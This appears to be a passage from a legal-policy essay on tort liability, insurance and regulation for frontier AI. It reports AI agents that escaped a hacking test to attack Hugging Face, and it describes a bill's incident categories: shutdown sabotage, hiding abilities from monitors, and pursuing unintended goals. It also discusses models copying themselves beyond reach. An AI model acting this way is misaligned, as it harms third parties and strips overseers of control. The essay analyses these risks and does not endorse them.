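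The danger is that companies will influence the standard they have to meet. Courts can now find a whole industry careless, as Judge Hand did in the case of the tugs without radios. A strong safe harbour would take that power away. If an industry code written in early 2026 had required monitors only on released products, OpenAI could have run its hacking tests without them and still escaped liability for the attack on Hugging Face.

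The value of a certificate depends on how often unsafe developers get one. Let *s* be the share of developers that are safe, *a* the chance that a safe developer passes, and *b* the chance that an unsafe one passes. The probability that a certified developer is safe is

*s* × *a* / [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*]

Suppose half of all developers are safe and 95% of the safe ones pass an audit. If a strict auditor passes only 10% of the unsafe ones, a certified developer has a 90% chance of being safe. If a lenient auditor passes 70% of them, the chance is 58%, hardly better than the 50% before the audit. A court that treated the lenient auditor's certificate as a complete defence would ignore much better evidence, such as the developer's own logs.

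The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would require outside evaluators to check large developers for catastrophic risks, but the evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could also pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. One critic, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A safe harbour would give developers even more reason to choose a lenient evaluator. Legislators could reduce the problem by having a public body assign the evaluators, or by treating certification as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof.

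### Protection in return for disclosure

Under some proposals, developers would only have to publish information to be protected from liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covers AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use in their work. A developer would be immune from civil suits over the AI's errors if it published the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of the model's performance and limits, and kept both up to date. It would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or deliberately misled people.

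Under the RISE Act, for example, if an AI system misread a scan and a radiologist accepted the result, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice. To recover from the developer, the patient would have to show that the developer's documents were missing or out of date, or that the developer had been reckless. This makes some sense if the radiologist can check the AI's work, but less if the system detects patterns that no radiologist can. A developer can also publish a weakness in its system without fixing it. The Act would not have affected the 2026 break-ins, because no professional was using those agents to advise a client.

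Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, from 2026, offered broader protection. A frontier developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *WIRED*. That July, Illinois instead adopted SB 315, a frontier AI law that requires independent audits.

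Illinois's SB 3444 is almost the opposite of the ARCH Act, which would make developers strictly liable from the hundredth death. Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer could have been liable if 99 people were killed or injured, but not if 100 were. A company about to release a dangerous model should have more reason to be careful as the possible harm grows, and this rule would give it less. A defender of the rule might argue that the threat of a lawsuit adds little anyway, because no company could pay for such a disaster.

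Published accounts of the Anthropic draft mention no protection from damages and no new right to claim them, but the draft would affect lawsuits by overriding some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that it would displace frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53 and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only the US Commerce Department could seek such a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened over $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

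The draft might make little difference to a victim seeking money. But if it became law, the Florida Attorney General's request that a court block the development of models without independent oversight could fail. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

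Ball's draft statute would override less. For three years, states could not place new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. It leaves the common law in place and says that tort law suits fast-changing technology better than licensing does. It would also require large developers of products that children may use to publish the rules their models must never break, which would help some plaintiffs by letting them compare those rules with what the model did.

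### Two bills that keep fault

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 gives the most detailed account of its terms. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators, the people or companies running an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said that executives could go to prison under the bill's criminal penalties.

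This would remove the biggest obstacle to a CFAA claim, the requirement to prove intent. The hotel-booking company would instead have to prove the break-in, its losses and the lack of reasonable safeguards. It could easily show that the developer knew its agent could hack, because the developer was testing that ability. If the bill kept the CFAA's definition of loss, the company could also claim the $42 million in profit it lost while its website was down, without arguing that overwritten files are damaged property. The bill would have to override the CFAA's clause that rules out claims for negligent software design.

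The exact standard of fault matters. Before the bill was announced, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making developers liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, which is harder to prove than that someone should have known about it. If the booking company's developer left out a $100,000 monitor because nobody had thought about it, that could be careless enough for the version 葉 describes, but it would probably not be reckless. A low standard is also more worrying in a criminal law, because an engineer could face prison for a mistake.

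Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. He compared AI to a toy car, since parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue for defective design, failure to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a product that is unreasonably dangerous or defective. For design and warning claims, the plaintiff would have to prove a lack of reasonable care.

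The LEAD Act could help the booking company even though the developer had not sold the agent, because the bill also covers anyone who designs a system for their own commercial use. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as those who may sue. The booking company might have to persuade an attorney general to act for it, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

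Under the bill, a deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then try to recover the money from the developer. Supporters of fault-based liability object that this could put the cost on a company that did nothing wrong. The justification is that the deployer chose the developer, while a third party chose neither company. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which conflicts directly with Ball's preference for contracts. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then.

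### The hearing of 30 September 2026

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley pushed for strict developer liability. But his example at the hearing was a company that makes a product "in a reckless kind of way" and shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, and liability for recklessness is fault-based. He also rejected AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption and objected to letting them write their own regulations.

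Paul Ohm went further than Hawley's bill on one point. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested letting victims sue under the CFAA when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. This approach gives the strictest protection against physical injury, as much of tort law already does. The booking company would have to rely on the CFAA claim.

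Other witnesses wanted ways to find problems before anyone had to sue. Chris Painter, president of METR, asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent evaluators working inside companies, and rules to preserve agents' chains of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use for safety research. These measures would help a fault rule work, because a plaintiff needs records to prove carelessness.

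The senators most reluctant to regulate mainly cited competition with China. Rick Scott said the country had to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst said it must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Both are Republicans, as is Hawley. Liability could put American companies at a disadvantage if their Chinese rivals did not face it. The LEAD Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States whom plaintiffs can serve with a lawsuit, although collecting money from a company with no American assets would still be difficult.

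Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. The day after the White House announced a "morally binding" commitment from AI executives, Andy Kim said that voluntary promises were not enough. Richard Blumenthal promoted his and Hawley's earlier bill for government testing of advanced AI. Sam Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, and that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

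The table compares the rules that keep fault or limit liability.

| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Whoever was careless | Duty, carelessness, causation and, usually, injury or property damage | Reasonable care |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, for developers | The developer | A hacking loss, inadequate safeguards, and that the developer knew or should have known its agent could hack | The safeguards were reasonable |
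| Hawley–Murphy bill, for operators | The person or company running the agent | The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage | It did not know |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or sometimes the deployer | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous or defective product | Reasonable care, or no defect |
| RISE Act | Usually the professional who used the AI | Malpractice; to reach the developer, missing documents or recklessness | The developer published the required documents |
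| California's SB 813, original version | The developer, if it had no certificate | The same as under existing law | Certification |
| Illinois's SB 3444, for large disasters | The developer, in limited cases | Intent or recklessness, or missing reports along with an ordinary legal claim | Published reports and no recklessness |
| Ball's contract system | The developer or its customer, as they agreed | A loss that the contract covers | A shield from tort claims |

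## When the harm is too large to pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Neither strict liability nor negligence fully deters such a company, because a court can take only what the company has.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. A disaster that cost other people $1 trillion would bankrupt it, and so would one that cost $100 trillion, so the company faces the same penalty for both. If *W* is what the company is worth and *L* is a larger loss that it causes, the share of the loss it can ignore is

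1 − *W* / *L*

The table assumes that each disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, and that courts would hold the company liable.

| Disaster | Expected yearly harm | Company's expected yearly bill | Share of the harm it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | 99.5% |
| Human extinction | Beyond any sum of money | Nothing | All of it |

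A safeguard that cut the disaster's damage from $100 trillion to $1 trillion would save other people an expected $9.9 billion a year, but it would save the company nothing.

After a lasting loss of control, courts might still exist, but they could hardly collect damages from a company that no longer controlled its systems. The company's owners and staff would suffer too, which gives them a reason to avoid the disaster even without legal liability. But their losses would be a tiny part of the total, and that reason is weak for anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

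A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because its shares would collapse after a disaster. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, but it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers might compete with victims for the money. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warns that the losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

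### Compulsory insurance

Most countries forbid people to drive without insurance, partly because few drivers could pay for a serious crash. A legislature could likewise forbid companies to train or release frontier models without insurance against the harm those models might cause. In the example, an insurer that agreed to cover the $500 billion that the developer could not pay after a $1 trillion disaster would have to charge at least $50 million a year. The developer would then face the whole expected cost of $100 million, and could lower its premium by adopting safeguards that the insurer trusted.

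Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives further reasons to make this insurance compulsory. The fastest-growing developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay according to the insurer's estimate instead of their own. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would lose a lot of money in a disaster.

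But no insurer could promise $500 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that insurers worldwide paid about $137 billion for natural disasters in 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly bought cover for new AI risks of up to $300 million, or 0.06% of $500 billion (Insurance Journal, 2025). One person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower.

Some developers have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement, according to EconoFact. Setting money aside makes it more likely that cash is available for a claim, but it does not raise the limit on what the company can pay, because the company already had the money.

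### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Ordinary business policies used to cover many losses involving AI because they didn't mention it, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers began to end this coverage in 2025, when the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors, professionals and people who manage pension funds (Carrier Management, 2026).

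In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, offered them three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Under that wording, if a restaurant used a chatbot to write its cleaning rota, the chatbot left out a fridge, and customers got food poisoning, the insurer could argue that the illness arose out of generative AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

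Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten, costing $10 million, and will hardly ever see more than 25. If all the businesses use the same AI model and every claim would come from the same fault in that model, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes a factory's entire defective run before anybody notices.

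Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, said that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all, according to a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management. In July he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Doyle said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date", so insurers are reacting more to possible losses than to claims they have paid. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up the market, because Allen thinks good insurance would encourage businesses to use AI.

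A few insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reported that CFC added this cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after its rival Beazley had introduced its own. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported that Cowbell launched a separate policy in November for small and medium-sized businesses, covering liability to others caused by AI agents. That policy might help a small business whose agent deletes a client's files, but it isn't meant for disasters that would bankrupt a frontier developer.

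Investors could supply some of the missing money. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a version of the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance and earn a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of the money if the disaster happens. A developer with unpredictable systems would have to pay more interest, which would give it a reason to make them safer. The proposal concerns present-day AI. Investors could not price the risk of extinction any better than insurers can, because they would not survive to bear the loss.

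### The nuclear precedent

American electricity companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They did not want to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, and no insurer would cover the worst case. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now pays victims from two sources. Under the amounts in force since 2024, the operator of each large power plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor pays up to about $166 million per reactor into a shared pool, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the two sources provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that total, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

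*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a smaller European system under the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in all.

These sums would not cover the worst accidents. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. Japanese law put no cap on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, and the government had to take control of the company and advance the money. Removing a cap therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

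*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout would copy several parts of the nuclear model for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable to third parties, which would limit legal costs and stop one disaster from producing claims on many policies. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure against it. Insurers would probably have to form a pool, as they did for nuclear power. With no rivals to undercut them, the insurers could insist on safety measures.

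Trout's best evidence comes from the nuclear industry. American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. After one company ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An owner that must help pay for other owners' accidents has good reason to support inspections like these.

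The cap is harder to justify for AI. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. But scaling back may be the right response if a project stays very dangerous after every precaution, and this is a central argument for strict liability. Trout also wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves. In 2024, $200 billion was more than OpenAI or Anthropic was worth. For a company worth $500 billion, the same cap would protect $300 billion of its assets from victims' claims, so by his own reasoning the cap should now be higher.

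A shared pool would also be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Only a few companies train frontier models, so each would have to promise far more money than a reactor owner does, and a disaster at one of them could destroy the value of the others. Insurers would find models harder to inspect because developers replace them within months, while a reactor runs for decades on much the same design.

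*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a companion paper by Trout, proposes that the government insure risks no private insurer could cover and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. Developers would pay before any disaster, so the fee could discourage even a risk of extinction, though its effect would depend on how accurate the estimates were. Weil's punitive damages have the same purpose, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first.

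Haykel also discusses a no-fault scheme, which would compensate victims quickly without determining who was to blame. That would help the hotel-booking company recover its losses without a trial. But if taxpayers financed the scheme, or every developer paid the same amount, it would give developers no reason to be safer.

### Rules that act before the harm

Shavell, the economist who set out the general argument for strict liability, compared liability with safety regulation in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it costs less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might not be sued. Frontier developers know more than regulators, but for the largest disasters the inability to pay matters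 more, because even a well-informed company will take too little care if it ignores 99.5% of the harm.

Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for large models, also concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is "urgently required". It could take the form of a licence, as it does for nuclear plants and new drugs. A developer would have to satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model, and the regulator could refuse even a developer that could pay for most accidents.

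The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government power over AI models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop.

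The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- the model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
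- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage; or
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, and the government would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

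Three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, so the government could act on a warning sign before anyone was hurt. Even the higher penalty would cost a $500 billion company only about 1.5% of its value if it refused to comply for a year. But the penalty, unlike damages for a disaster, would come due while the company still had money to pay it.

The bill has a large gap because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the attack stopped being part of the test when the agents left the testing environment, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that the bill did not apply. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI came forward, which may explain the gap. Lieu nevertheless cited the attacks as a reason to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to CNBC's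 *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

A shutdown order also works only if people can still carry it out. It would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers nobody could find, or one whose published weights thousands of people had downloaded. In a passive loss of control, people could shut the system down but might be unable to manage without it. The bill addresses a small version of this problem by having the Secretary consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and by suggesting backup systems.

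Audits could find some dangers earlier. Another bipartisan bill would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models, and federally licensed organisations would audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The fine would be $1 million per violation, which is small for a large company. The audits are more valuable than the fine if somebody can act on what they find. Developers have objected to the audits and to having to share data.

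### Legal rights and duties for AI systems

Because deterring the developer may not be enough, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more radical proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that the law should give some future AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, which companies already have. Their argument is based on human safety, not the welfare of AI.

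They describe people and a capable, misaligned AI system as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual peace is worth 3 to each side. If one side attacks while the other stays peaceful, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Now suppose the AI system can own property and trade with people, which raises the value of lasting peace to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so each side does better by keeping the peace as long as it expects the other to do the same.

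An AI system that owned property could also have legal duties. It could pay damages from its earnings, and the threat of losing those earnings might deter it from causing harm. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be harmed would do little for safety alone, because it would not create ongoing trade between AI systems and humans.

The argument depends on people having something the system wants to buy. If a far more capable system could make everything for itself, the value of peace in the example might fall from 6 to 4, and attacking would again be the system's better option. The argument also assumes that the system has stable goals and plans ahead, which researchers have not established for current models.

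The main legal objection to the proposal is that developers could use AI systems to escape liability, which would make the judgment-proof problem worse. If an agent with $10,000 in its own account caused the booking company's $50 million loss, and the law held only the agent responsible, the victim would recover almost nothing. English law currently avoids this by placing any liability on people or companies, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects legal personhood as a basis for AI liability and prefers to examine the conduct of the people involved.

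Salib and Goldstein's proposal could still leave the developer liable. A legislature could hold the developer and the agent liable together, or require every agent with legal rights to carry insurance. But victims would then rely mostly on the developer's liability for compensation, and the case for giving the agent rights would depend on whether those rights prevented conflict.

### What liability can still do

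Liability can still help prevent catastrophes, though some people conclude that it is useless against them. The $500 billion company can pay in full for any harm up to $500 billion, which includes every incident disclosed in 2026 and disasters thousands of times larger. The law can therefore encourage it to prevent those harms, and some of the same precautions would also prevent much worse ones.

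Suppose the company's agents cause an expected $50 million of damage each year by breaking into other companies' systems. The company's expected bill for the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster is another $50 million. A monitor would prevent 80% of both. If the company is liable for all of this, the monitor would save it $80 million a year, so it would be willing to pay $30 million for it. The $40 million saved on break-ins alone would justify that price. Everyone else would gain an expected $8 billion a year in protection from the disaster, although the company had no financial reason to provide most of that protection.

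But the company would not buy a $1 billion safeguard that worked equally well, even though it would be worth eight times its cost. So liability can get companies to adopt cheap precautions that work against both small and large harms, but not expensive precautions or those that work only against the largest harms.

An economic model gives a similar result. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024, since published in *The Economic Journal*) models a company that decides how much control to give the AI in a product such as a self-driving car, and how much to spend on research. The AI can cause ordinary accidents, but it may also create an extreme risk of harm too large for the company to be held fully liable. A company that does not bear the extreme risk tends to give the AI too much autonomy.

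The reasoning is easier to see with invented figures. Suppose every million miles of automated driving is worth $300,000 to the company, causes $200,000 of ordinary accidents and adds $150,000 of expected loss from a disaster nobody could pay for. The total harm is $350,000, so the driving is not worthwhile for society. The company would still do it, because its bill is only $200,000. If courts multiplied its liability for ordinary accidents by

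(200,000 + 150,000) / 200,000 = 1.75

its bill would match the total harm, and it would leave the driving to people. Chen and Hua find that raising liability above the actual harm in this way can make society better off, even when it reduces the company's research.

The method fails when research could reduce the extreme risk without reducing ordinary accidents. A project that halved the extreme risk would be worth $75,000 per million miles to society, but the company would owe the same amount because the project would not prevent any ordinary accidents. In the model, no liability rule is fully efficient in this case, and regulation that limits the extreme risk directly can do better. A regulator would still need a rough estimate of that risk, as would a court choosing the multiplier.

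## How the estimate of risk changes the choice of rule

People who agree on how likely an AI disaster is can still disagree about strict liability. An estimate of the risk can affect who pays in four ways, each requiring a different degree of precision.

| Decision | What someone has to estimate | How precise the estimate must be |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Whether a reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm | Rough |
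| Was the developer careless? | How much a precaution would have reduced the expected loss | Good enough to compare with the precaution's cost |
| Is the activity abnormally dangerous? | How much risk remains despite reasonable care | Good enough to call the risk "highly significant" |
| What should an insurer charge? | The yearly chance and size of claims | A figure, which costs the insurer money if it is too low |

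### One safeguard and three estimates

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $200 million a year and halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss to other people. If *p* is the chance without the safeguard, leaving it out is negligent under Judge Hand's test when

$200 million < ½ × *p* × $1 trillion

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected loss it prevents each year | Is leaving it out negligent? |
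|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50 million | No |
| 1% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $50 billion | Yes |

The verdict on whether the developer was careless changes when the estimated risk crosses 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A sceptic who says 0.01% and a worried researcher who says 1% would therefore reach different verdicts, even if they agreed about everything the developer did. Two worried researchers who said 1% and 10% would reach the same one.

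The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The sceptics' estimate is about 0.0016% a year when spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the worried group's is about 0.3%. Those figures cover all developers together, so one company's share would be smaller. But an existential catastrophe would cost far more than $1 trillion. If a court were willing to consider a loss of $100 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.0004%, and a developer responsible for a third of the sceptics' risk would be negligent to leave the safeguard out.

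A manager who does not know which expert to believe could average their estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. If the sceptic's 0.01% has a 90% chance of being right and the worried researcher's 1% has a 10% chance, the average is 0.109%, well above the threshold for buying the safeguard. The safeguard would be worth buying even if the worried researcher had only about a 3% chance of being right. For an expert who estimated 10%, a 0.3% chance would be enough, so one extreme witness could decide the case if jurors reasoned this way.

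A jury that was 90% sure the sceptic was right would side with the developer if it asked whether the risk was more likely than not to exceed 0.04%. It could side with the victim on the same evidence if it asked instead what a reasonable developer would have done, knowing that experts disagreed. The second question seems closer to the law, because negligence depends on how a reasonable person would have acted on the information available.

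Two cases in English law show how courts treat small risks. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the street. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), oil spilled from a ship caught fire in Sydney harbour. The risk of fire was also small, but the ship's operator was liable because its engineer could have stopped the spill at no cost. A $200 million safeguard against a 0.01% risk is more like building a higher fence around the cricket ground. Switching on monitors that a developer already owns, as OpenAI could have done before the Hugging Face attack, is more like stopping the oil spill.

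The cost of a safeguard can be uncertain too. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts cannot easily say how much effort is reasonable, because nobody can check a neural network line by line as they would ordinary software. Courts may then reason backwards from the accident and assume that the developer omitted something.

A trillion-dollar risk could be relevant in a case about a much smaller loss. The victim's loss must be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless, and a break-in is a smaller version of the danger that a safeguard against escaping agents is meant to prevent. The hotel-booking company could therefore argue that the risk of disaster made the safeguard worth buying, although it could claim only its own loss.

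### Which experts a jury would hear

In an American federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have often considered whether anyone can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other experts accept it. California's courts also exclude speculative opinions. Estimates of the risk of an unprecedented disaster do badly on these tests. An opposing lawyer would point out, for example, that Carlsmith's own estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

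A federal judge considered such estimates in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers called the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert on AI safety. At a March 2026 hearing, OpenAI's lawyers said he had no scientific basis for putting the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. They also argued that jurors might start to worry about their own families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

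In a deposition three months earlier, a lawyer had asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He called it "the right question" but said he did not know where the widely quoted figures came from, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He mainly argued that people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing experts had said suggested the real risk was near that low.

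In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed only part of Russell's evidence. He could testify that AI presents "substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction" unless people learn more about controlling it. He could not give his opinion that the risks might become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's probabilities that he did not adopt himself, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. The judge also thought the danger of prejudice substantially outweighed what the figures could prove.

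Her ruling does not settle what would happen in a negligence case. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she told the lawyers "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The probability of a disaster would be much more relevant if the victim had to show that a safeguard was worth its cost. An expert who made an independent estimate would also avoid the objection to repeating other people's figures, but would still have to defend the method.

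Evidence about smaller harms is easier to admit. A developer can count how many of its test runs ended in a break-in, as Anthropic did, and the other side's expert can check the count. If the judge excludes every estimate of the larger risk, the victim cannot prove that the $200 million safeguard was worth buying, and the developer wins on that point. So strict rules of evidence favour the sceptical view under negligence, even if the worried researchers are right. The booking company could avoid the problem by basing its case on a $100,000 monitor that was worth its cost for preventing ordinary break-ins.

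Courts could also infer carelessness from what the AI did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar rule for large models. If a model did something closely comparable to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hacking a hotel website would fit this description. The developer would not be automatically liable, but the victim could avoid a dispute between experts over a probability that neither side can measure.

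### A company's own warnings

A victim can also quote the developer, because American hearsay rules generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and often its employees' statements about their work. Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks, and the leader of its alignment science team has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. After the 2026 incidents, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

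In the Musk case, OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as speculative and alarmist. But The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement as Russell, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A jury that heard both statements might not believe OpenAI if it said it could never have imagined a disaster.

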